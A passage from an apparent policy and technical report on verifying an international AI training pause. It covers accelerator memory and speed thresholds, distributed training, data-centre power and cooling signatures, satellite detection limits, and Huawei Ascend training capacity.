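| A100 (larger version) | 80 | 200 |
| H100 | 80 | 200 |
| B200 | 192 | 84 |
| B300 | 288 | 56 |
| Rubin | 288 | 56 |
| Rubin Ultra, as first planned | about 1,000 | 16 |
| Rubin Ultra, reported test versions | 192–256 | 63–84 |

A 72-chip Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, so it could hold the whole state and leave 4.7 TB for activations. The same state would fill 25 eight-chip H100 servers.

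Nvidia meant Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, to be the first accelerator with a terabyte of memory, and it showed a version with that much in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*). That plan now looks doubtful. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that a memory shortage led Nvidia to evaluate smaller configurations and that it had not settled on a final one as of August. The test versions in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, which cites the news site The Information. Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (September 2026) describes a move from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones. A forecast that 16 chips will hold a trillion-parameter model in 2027 is probably wrong by a factor of four or five.

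### Sharding, recomputation and offloading

These chip counts assume that the cluster stores the training state only once. In plain data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the training state and processes different text, so every chip would need 16 TB. Sharding divides the state among the chips. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the memory per chip under *ZeRO*'s method as 2 + 14/N bytes per parameter when the gradients and optimiser state are divided across N chips, and 16/N when the weights are divided as well. On 200 chips, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 TB per chip with the weights undivided and 80 GB with everything divided.

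Sharding adds communication, because a chip has to fetch each layer's weights from the others before it can use them. The formulas in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how much. Plain data parallelism combines the 16-bit gradients from all chips once per training step, which moves about 4 bytes per parameter in and out of each chip. Full sharding moves about 6 bytes per parameter, because it collects the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and distributes the gradients once.

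For a trillion parameters, the exchange is 6 TB per step. Sending that much data takes two minutes at 400 gigabits per second, a common data-centre speed, and about four seconds over the links inside a Rubin rack. If each step covers 16 million tokens, the model uses 35 billion parameters per token, and the chips run at 40% of peak, the arithmetic takes about 21 seconds on 200 H100s and about four seconds on 56 Rubins. The H100s would therefore be idle most of the time, while the Rubins could do much of the exchange as they calculate.

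Developers avoid some of this traffic by giving each chip its own layers or experts and moving the tokens instead of the weights. But according to NVIDIA, sending tokens between experts can take up to 60% of the training time of a model like DeepSeek-V3 unless developers optimise this communication.

The software can also save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them in the backward pass. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which increases the computation by up to a third.

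Offloading moves data out of HBM. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version in which the 32-bit master weights and Adam's averages stay in the ordinary memory of the server's CPU, which also performs the updates. At most 4 bytes per parameter then remain on the accelerators, or 4 TB for the trillion-parameter model. Fourteen Rubins could hold that, but the other 12 TB has to fit in CPU memory. NVIDIA lists up to 1.5 TB for each Vera CPU, which serves two Rubins, so the eight CPUs that come with 16 Rubins would have just enough. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA has decided to halve that memory, which would raise the minimum to 32 Rubins.

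Moving data between CPU and accelerator slows training somewhat, though software can overlap much of this traffic with calculation. The larger slowdown comes from using fewer chips, since 16 Rubins have less than a third of the speed of 56. Offloading reduces the number of chips needed for memory, but not the number needed to train at a given speed.

### When memory sets the minimum and when speed does

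Training speed, rather than memory, nearly always determines the smallest workable cluster for a dense model. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, is that training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of C FLOP therefore suits a model with √(C/120) parameters. The table compares the number of chips needed to hold such a model with the number needed to finish training in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, using FP8 on the H100 and NVFP4 on Rubin.

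| Run (FLOP) | Parameters (billion) | Training state (TB) | H100s for memory | H100s for speed | Rubins for memory | Rubins for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 | 1.5 | 19 | 163 | 6 | 10 |
| 10^25 | 289 | 4.6 | 58 | 1,625 | 17 | 92 |
| 10^26 | 913 | 14.6 | 183 | 16,250 | 51 | 919 |

A training run that uses ten times the computation needs ten times the speed to finish in the same time, but only about three times the memory, because the extra computation goes partly into a bigger model and partly into more text. Memory therefore matters most for small runs on fast chips.

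Memory also matters more for mixture-of-experts models, since every expert has to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by NVIDIA's count and uses 37 billion per token. The next table shows how long it would take to train the trillion-parameter model, which uses 35 billion per token, on the smallest cluster that can hold its training state, again at 40% of peak.

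| Smallest cluster by memory | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 A100s, BF16 | 464 days | 13 years | 127 years |
| 200 H100s, FP8 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 56 B300s, FP4 | 38 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 56 Rubins, NVFP4 | 15 days | 148 days | 4 years |

A state that can wait longer than the time shown still needs that many chips, because the model won't fit on fewer without offloading. Finishing sooner requires more chips. With a 90-day deadline, memory sets the minimum cluster size only for the 10^24 run on H100s and later chips. For that run, replacing B300s with Rubins shortens training from 38 days to 15 but does not shrink the cluster.

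These times are optimistic, since mixture-of-experts models run well below 40% of peak. NVIDIA measured 1,233 TFLOP/s per B300 on DeepSeek-V3. If a Rubin is twice as fast, as it nearly was in MLPerf, 56 Rubins would take about 84 days for 10^24 FLOP and over two years for 10^25. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would then need about as many chips for memory as for speed.

However, an inspector can't treat 56 Rubins as the minimum, because the state chooses the model. The dense model in the earlier table fits on six Rubins.

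### MIRI's memory limit

The MIRI draft originally set its threshold for monitoring clusters by speed alone, at 16 H100-equivalents. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory threshold, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of HBM (the amount on 16 H100s) would also have to register.

The change responds to the possibility that one run could be spread over many small sites, each below the speed limit. The draft already forbade such networks, but an inspector who found one site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI had expected ordinary internet connections to be too slow for training. Newer methods weaken that assumption by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results.

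For *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator that extrapolates from published distributed-training experiments. It assumes connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those in a data centre. Under that assumption, a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as one in a single cluster. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could still exceed every training threshold proposed so far.

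Memory matters because each site has to hold a whole copy of the model. If the copy doesn't fit, the developer can train a smaller model on more text than is efficient, or split the model between sites and send intermediate results over the slow connections. Both waste computation. Rahman calculates that the memory limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The lower figure works out to 14 bytes per parameter, which fills the 1,280 GB and leaves no room for activations, so the real maximum is probably smaller.

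According to the April announcement, the limit would nearly double the cost and require five times as many sites. The full report, from May, keeps the fivefold increase for a model of equal quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at roughly 50%. The two cost figures may describe runs of different sizes, since the announcement referred to "frontier-scale" models. The May figure is the better one to use for a 10^25 FLOP run because it is later and more specific. The number of sites probably matters more to a state than the money, since every extra site needs staff and equipment that someone might notice or report. Rahman rates the limit as moderately effective against states and expects it to make cheating harder without preventing it.

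These figures are rough. The simulator's efficiency estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extrapolates from these to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind had 72 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's limit. It is much more certain that the memory limit hinders a cheat than how much it does, because the hindrance follows from the size of the model.

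### Which chips each limit catches first

The table shows how many whole chips a site could have without registering. It gives the speed limit under both readings of the draft, one using highest TPP and the other using 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Speed limit, highest TPP | Speed limit, 16-bit speed | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
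| B300 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Rubin | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The memory limit has its largest effect on A100s, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s hold 4,000 GB, more than three times what 16 H100s hold, but their combined speed is just under the speed limit. At 50% utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four years. The 16 A100s allowed under the memory limit would take almost 13 years, so the limit also slows a run that stays on one site.

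Memory is also the tighter limit for some other chips. A cluster of GH200s, H100-generation chips with up to 144 GB each, reaches the memory limit after eight chips and the speed limit after 16. By Rahman's figures, the speed limit allows 49 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, but the memory limit allows only 20. Google's TPU v6e has so little memory that the speed limit is tighter, allowing 17 chips with a total of 544 GB.

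With Rubin chips, a site reaches the speed limit first under either reading, so the memory limit changes nothing. For the B200, the two limits differ by at most one chip. For the B300, they allow the same number of chips if the parties count by highest TPP. If the parties count by 16-bit speed, the memory limit would cut the allowance from seven chips to four, which would partly make up for the 4-bit speed that the 16-bit count leaves out.

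The extra burden on legitimate users is small. An eight-chip A100 or H100 server has 640 GB, half the limit, and an eight-chip B200 server would already have to register because of its speed. The new definition leaves a gap because it counts only accelerator memory, and offloading moves most of the training state elsewhere. Counting CPU memory too would close that gap, but it would also cover many servers that have nothing to do with AI.

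## Electricity, cooling and what an observer can see

A site full of AI chips draws power day and night and turns nearly all of it into heat, which it has to release outdoors. Both the power use and the heat can reveal the site to an observer at a distance. Newer chips need less electricity for the same training run, so they leave a smaller trace. But they produce so much heat per rack that they need special cooling equipment.

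### Operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's peak speed by its power limit gives its operations per joule. *Wattlytics* (2026) lists 100 to 400 watts for the A100. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives limits of 700 watts for the H100, 1,000 for the B200 in eight-chip servers and 1,200 for the rack version. Rubin's limit is less settled. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts when it projects the performance of a four-chip Rubin system, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes an increase from 1,800 to 2,300.

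The last three columns show trillions of operations per joule at peak speed.

| Chip | Power limit (watts) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | not native | not native |
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | not native |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

At 16 bits, a Rubin is no more efficient than a B200, and at 2,300 watts it is almost a quarter less efficient. Its efficiency advantage over the B200 comes entirely from shorter number formats. A Rubin performs two to three times as many operations per joule as an A100 when both work at 16 bits, and 20 to 25 times as many when the Rubin works in NVFP4.

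Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (23 October 2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. At that rate, the best chip of 2026 would be 7.5 times as efficient as the A100 at 16 bits, but Rubin falls far short. Nvidia's 16-bit efficiency rose by 35% a year from the A100 to the H100 and by 26% a year from the H100 to the B200, then stopped rising. In each chip's fastest format, however, efficiency rose by 64% to 71% a year between the A100 and Rubin. A verifier who extrapolated the 40% trend would therefore overestimate progress in 16-bit training and underestimate it in 4-bit training.

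Chips rarely run at the power limits and peak speeds on their datasheets. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the energy that H100s and B200s use to run finished models at equal response times. For language models, the B200 used a median of 35% less, close to the 37% that the datasheet figures in the table imply for FP8. Individual results ranged from 53% more energy to 82% less, partly because small models leave much of a B200 idle. The difference probably varies less in training, which keeps chips busier.

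### Power for the 90-day run

The energy the chips use in a training run is the run's total FLOP divided by the chips' operations per joule and by their utilisation. For 10^25 FLOP on H100s in FP8 at 40% utilisation, that is 10^25 / (2.83 × 10^12 × 0.4), or about 8.8 × 10^12 joules. Over 90 days, the average power draw is 1.14 megawatts (MW).

The whole site draws more than the chips, because CPUs, network equipment, cooling and power conversion also need electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get the power of all the computing equipment. Epoch derived this factor from B200 racks and uses it where it lacks better data. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators to cover cooling and losses. For the 1,625 H100s in this run, this gives 2.4 to 2.8 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International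 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or about 2 MW for 1,625.

NVIDIA says 100 MW can power 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. That looks optimistic, because if every chip drew 2.3 kW, the chips alone would use 92 of the 100 MW. The figure assumes the use of MaxLPS, software that moves power between chips and racks from moment to moment. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget. The server maker Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* is more cautious, allowing 5 MW for 1,152 Rubins, or 4.3 kW each.

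| Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | Site power per chip (kW) | Site power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,300 A100s, BF16 | 0.8–1.0 | 8.6–10 |
| 1,625 H100s, FP8 | 1.2–1.7 | 2.0–2.8 |
| 357 B200s, FP4 | 2.1–2.4 | 0.75–0.87 |
| 184 Rubins, FP8 | 2.5–4.3 | 0.46–0.80 |
| 92 Rubins, NVFP4 | 2.5–4.3 | 0.23–0.40 |

The A100 and B200 rows use Epoch's factors. Scher and Thiergart compare their 6 MW to the consumption of about 5,500 US homes. At that rate, the H100 site uses as much electricity as roughly 2,000 homes, and a site with 92 Rubins uses as much as roughly 300.

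The table assumes 40% utilisation. At measured speeds instead, and with an allowance for failures, the run needs about 2,350 H100s or 270 to 340 Rubins. The H100s would draw 2.8 to 4.0 MW and the Rubins 0.7 to 1.5 MW, so switching to Rubins would cut the power to about a third, not to the eighth implied by the table's figures. Power might fall somewhat further, since chips that spend much of their time waiting for data draw less than their limit.

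A training run uses nearly the same total energy however long it takes. A state that spreads the run over a year instead of 90 days therefore needs about a quarter of the power, but it gives other states four times as long to find the site.

### From air-cooled servers to liquid-cooled racks

An air-cooled server with eight A100s or H100s draws roughly 6 to 10 kW. A rack of 72 B200s draws about 120 kW, and Supermicro sizes the cooling for a Rubin rack at 227 kW. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*, a vendor's blog post, describes a design for 2027 with 576 dies in a 600 kW rack.

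| System | Chips | Power (kW) | Main cooling | Systems for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 8 | about 6 | air | 1,288 |
| H100 server | 8 | about 10 | air | 204 |
| B200 rack, FP4 | 72 | about 120 | liquid | 5 |
| Rubin rack, NVFP4 | 72 | 227 | liquid | 2 |

Air can't remove heat fast enough from chips this powerful. Before Rubin, liquid-cooled servers used liquid for the main processors and fans for everything else. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Rubin systems cool every component with liquid and have no fans. Equipment that took up six slots in a rack now fits in two.

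A mixture of three parts water to one part propylene glycol flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit directly on the processors. It can enter at up to 45°C and leaves about 10 degrees warmer. A coolant distribution unit circulates the liquid and transfers its heat to outdoor equipment.

A chiller is a refrigeration machine, like a large air conditioner. It can cool the liquid below the temperature of the outside air, but it uses a lot of electricity. Air-cooled chillers are boxes that stand outside, with rows of small fans on top. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors and send their heat to cooling towers, which release it mainly by evaporating water. A dry cooler is a large radiator with outside air blowing through it.

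Warm-water cooling makes dry coolers practical, because outside air can cool a liquid only if the air is colder than the liquid, and almost everywhere the air stays below 45°C. Sites in suitable climates can therefore do without chillers or cooling towers. NVIDIA expects chillers to run for perhaps 1% of the year in some places, but concedes that Phoenix, Arizona, is a harder case than the Scottish Highlands. Operators can also choose other equipment, such as the cooling towers in Supermicro's Rubin design, which handle 1 MW each.

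Warm-water cooling removes some of the clues available to an observer. The site still releases the same heat for each megawatt it draws, and its dry coolers take up space outdoors. But dry coolers use almost no water, while cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons (10 million litres) per megawatt each year, so water records would no longer reveal the site. Racks without fans are also quieter. Fans in air-cooled halls can reach 85 decibels, and Koopmanschap and Barten list noise and vibration among the signals that could confirm a suspicion about a site if sensors are nearby.

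Liquid cooling also requires parts that an air-cooled H100 server doesn't. For a Rubin rack, SemiAnalysis lists cold plates, manifolds that divide the flow among the servers, and quick disconnects that let technicians remove a server without draining the system. The site also needs coolant distribution units. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centres.

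Such purchases were more telling when liquid cooling was rare. With Nvidia shipping more than 1,000 liquid-cooled Rubin racks a month, an order of fittings for two racks would hardly stand out. The records would be more useful for checking a buyer whom investigators already suspect.

### The smallest site a satellite can pick out

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how data centres become harder to detect as they get smaller. They assume 1 kW per H100, slightly less than Scher and Thiergart's 1.2 kW.

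| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plant | very, for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | little; hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | two to six small air-conditioning units | not at all; 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

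Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller buildings do. A cluster of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore a strong clue. The clue is much weaker at 1 MW, and at 0.1 MW the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

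The 10 MW limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

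Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this one study, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it fails at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods than public researchers. The limit is best read as a cautious estimate of what satellites can detect without other information.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A data centre's demand is high and nearly constant, while most businesses use less power at night. At 10 MW, a suspect site would be one of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, by a 2023 estimate, and investigators would also have to distinguish it from cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and other plants that run around the clock. At 0.1 MW, it would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the US alone. Investigators would also need help from the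 local electricity company, which a cheating state could block.

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across, but only on the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over the area.

### Estimating power from cooling units

Satellite images are more useful once an observer knows where to look. Epoch AI's researchers learn about most data centres from news reports, company announcements and earlier research. They then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

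To estimate a site's power, they identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. The power of the computing equipment follows from:

**computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

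The method is sometimes less accurate. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure, and it expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar sites.

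Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes larger errors in power estimates. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. When operators switch to dry coolers, analysts will be more likely to make this kind of mistake until they have enough examples to recalibrate their models.

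Measuring a known site is also much easier than finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Analysts can recognise the main features in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, but they usually need 30 centimetres or better to see the fans on air-cooled chillers. Large data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work. Smaller ones can go into existing buildings, so there may be no construction to see.

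As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Its researchers, who use public sources and commercial images, concentrate on large sites and haven't tried to find everything. Still, they have yet to locate about half of the world's capacity, even though most of its owners have no treaty to evade.

### How newer chips shift the limit

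A satellite observer sees equipment that handles a certain number of megawatts, but how much computing power those megawatts support depends on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 MW therefore applies only if the site contains H100s.

By its highest TPP, a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, so about 1,130 Rubins match 10,000 H100s. They fill 16 racks and draw 2.8 MW by NVIDIA's figure or 4.9 MW by Supermicro's. A site with that capacity now draws less power than the level at which Clymer's classifier worked reliably. If observers can find only sites above 10 MW, they could miss up to 10,000 H100s, or 2,300 to 4,000 Rubins, which equal 20,000 to 35,000 H100s. The smallest capacity that observers can count on finding is therefore 2 to 3.5 times as large with Rubins as with H100s. Using measured training speeds instead of TPP gives nearly the same result.

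Google's chips have the same effect as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site, which runs Google's chips, at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold in about two years, and the maximum capacity of a site under any fixed power limit would rise by the same factor.

Whether this matters for catching a covert run depends on the run's size. The table gives site power in megawatts for a 90-day run. The last column uses the number of Rubins after correcting for measured speeds and failures.

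| Run (FLOP) | A100s, BF16 | H100s, FP8 | Rubins, NVFP4 | Rubins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.07–0.15 |
| 10^25 | 8.6–10 | 2.0–2.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.7–1.5 |
| 10^26 | 86–100 | 20–28 | 2.3–4.0 | 7–15 |
| 10^27 | 860–1,000 | 200–280 | 23–40 | 70–150 |

A site for a 10^25 FLOP run would have needed close to the 10 MW limit with A100s, and well below it with H100s. Rubin shrinks the site further, but by 2022 it was probably already too small for satellites to detect. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, was too small for satellites to detect even with A100s.

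Rubin makes the biggest difference at 10^26 FLOP. With H100s, a run of that size needs a 20 to 28 MW site, which the classifier would probably find. With Rubins, the site is below the detection limit before correction and roughly at the limit after it. At 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose banning training, a 90-day run on any of these chips still needs a site large enough for satellites to find.

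Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their figures again assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. With Rubin chips, a site at the upper end of that range would draw 28 to 49 MW instead of 100 MW.

### Whether dense racks make small sites easier to spot

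Newer hardware may also help the observer. Some large data centres still have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI cites Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and expects such designs to become less viable as racks get denser. Scher and Thiergart also write that liquid cooling "might be distinct".

The cooling equipment at a dense site can also look too large for the building. Sixteen Rubin racks fit in a large room but release as much heat as a sizeable industrial plant. An analyst who saw several megawatts of cooling equipment beside a small building would have good reason to ask what was inside. The same mismatch makes a 10 MW site conspicuous, and denser racks could make sites of 3 to 5 MW conspicuous too.

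Liquid cooling probably adds little that an observer could see from outside, because the distinctive parts of a liquid-cooled rack are all indoors. The size of the outdoor equipment depends on the total heat, not on how tightly the operator packs the chips. A site with 92 Rubins releases at most about 0.4 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a typical air-cooled chiller handles a few hundred tons of refrigeration, or around 1 MW, and that hospitals and offices use the same machines. An observer who sees one outside a building therefore learns very little about what is inside.

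Scher and Thiergart similarly think cooling might distinguish AI sites from other data centres, but expect that a determined state could hide the difference. They also point out that better energy efficiency keeps reducing the power use that observers could detect. For a run of around 10^25 FLOP, the fall in total power seems to matter more than the rise in power density. For a run ten times as large, the higher density may make detection easier, partly offsetting the effect of better efficiency.

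Thermal images could make detection more likely because they show heat directly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can resolve thermal details 3.5 metres across. The Federation expects the satellite to show useful features of data centres, but did not test this, and its proposal concerns sites that are already running at large scale. Supermarkets, laundries and factories also give off heat, so thermal images would still leave many candidates in a search for a small site.

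Inspectors can learn much more from electricity use at a site they can reach. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power feed and looked for the regular rise and fall in demand as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. They detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator did not try to hide them. The method can show whether a declared or suspected data centre is training a model, but someone has to find the building first. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, and search for data centres as a backup.

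## Chinese accelerators and the time they add

Chips are easiest to track when China imports them. Nvidia's chips depend on factories in Taiwan, and the US requires export licences for many of them. But China also makes its own accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes about 80% of that output, by computing power, to Huawei. At the chips' rated speeds, a training run in FP8 takes about twice as long on Huawei's newest chips as on the same number of H100s, and more than 17 times as long as on the same number of Rubins.

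### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei announces plans for its Ascend accelerators at an annual conference. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives specifications for the 950, 960 and 970, and *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports the dates Huawei revised in September 2026. The 910C's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 960DT's memory capacity from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the manufacturing processes from Epoch AI. Speeds are in TFLOP/s.

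| Chip | Date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | not native (800 in BF16) | not native | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 7 nm class, partly from TSMC |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | SMIC N+3 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 |
| 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 14.4 TB/s | probably SMIC N+4 |

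US export controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. As a result, its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process TSMC uses for Rubin. Huawei also made the dies smaller in the 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because large dies contain more defects, which gets expensive on a less mature process.

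As a result, the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 500 TFLOP/s compared with 800. A developer who replaces 910Cs with 950s gains speed only by training in 8 or 4 bits. The 950's 4-bit format is MXFP4, the less accurate of the two 4-bit schemes, so it is safer to assume that a long run would use FP8.

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute die but different memory. Huawei intends the DT for training and the PR mainly for the first stage of running a finished model, when the model reads the prompt. A verifier should still count the PR, because its balance of compute and memory bandwidth is close to that of the H100, which developers routinely use for training. To reach full speed in FP8, the PR needs about 625 operations per byte read from memory, and the H100 needs about 590.

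### The 90-day run on Ascends

At 40% utilisation, a 950DT performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in FP8, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 3,200 of these chips, compared with 1,625 H100s. The table also shows how many chips are needed at lower utilisation, which is likely on Ascends because their software is less mature.

| Chip and format | Chips at 40% | Chips at 30% | Chips at 20% | Days with 1,000 chips at 40% |
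|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 1,625 | 2,170 | 3,250 | 146 |
| 910C, BF16 | 4,020 | 5,360 | 8,040 | 362 |
| 950DT, FP8 | 3,215 | 4,290 | 6,430 | 289 |
| 960DT, FP8 | 1,610 | 2,140 | 3,215 | 145 |
| 970, FP8 | 804 | 1,070 | 1,610 | 72 |

If a state has a fixed number of chips, using slower ones makes a training run longer. A run that takes 90 days on 1,625 H100s would take 178 days on the same number of 950DTs at equal utilisation, and almost a year at half the utilisation. Other states would have three to nine extra months to find the run.

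More chips also need more electricity. Huawei rates an accelerator card with a slower version of the 950PR at just under 600 watts. A 950DT probably draws more, but even at the same wattage, the site would need 4.0 to 4.7 MW at 40% utilisation and 8.1 to 9.4 MW at 20%, using Epoch AI's overhead factors. The H100 site needs 2.0 to 2.8 MW. A 10^25 FLOP run on Ascends with poor software would come close to the 10 MW at which Clymer's satellite classifier worked reliably. A 10^24 FLOP run would need a tenth as much power, well below that level.

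### Measured training runs

Several teams have trained very large models on Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei researchers, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 chips at 30.0% utilisation. An earlier setup with 4,000 chips reached only 18.9%. The chips were probably 910Bs, the predecessor of the 910C, because the team's simulations were for the 910B.

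Much of the work behind that gain was specific to the hardware. Before training, the team simulated around 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the chips. Ascends have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and network speed, which favours wide models with large matrices. The team also reorganised the traffic between servers, moved some activations to CPU memory and shifted experts between chips to even out the load. The final system processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or 126 billion a day. If the model uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, that is 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and the 6,000 chips would need almost a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

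*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) gives a more recent result for the 910C. A model with 505 billion parameters ran on 384 chips at 19.1% utilisation, or about 135 TFLOP/s per chip. The chips spent 31% of the time waiting for communication. At that speed, 384 chips would take 223 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 9,500 chips, more than twice as many as at 40% utilisation. The measurement covers only 21 training steps, so it leaves out failures and restarts, and it had no matched baseline.

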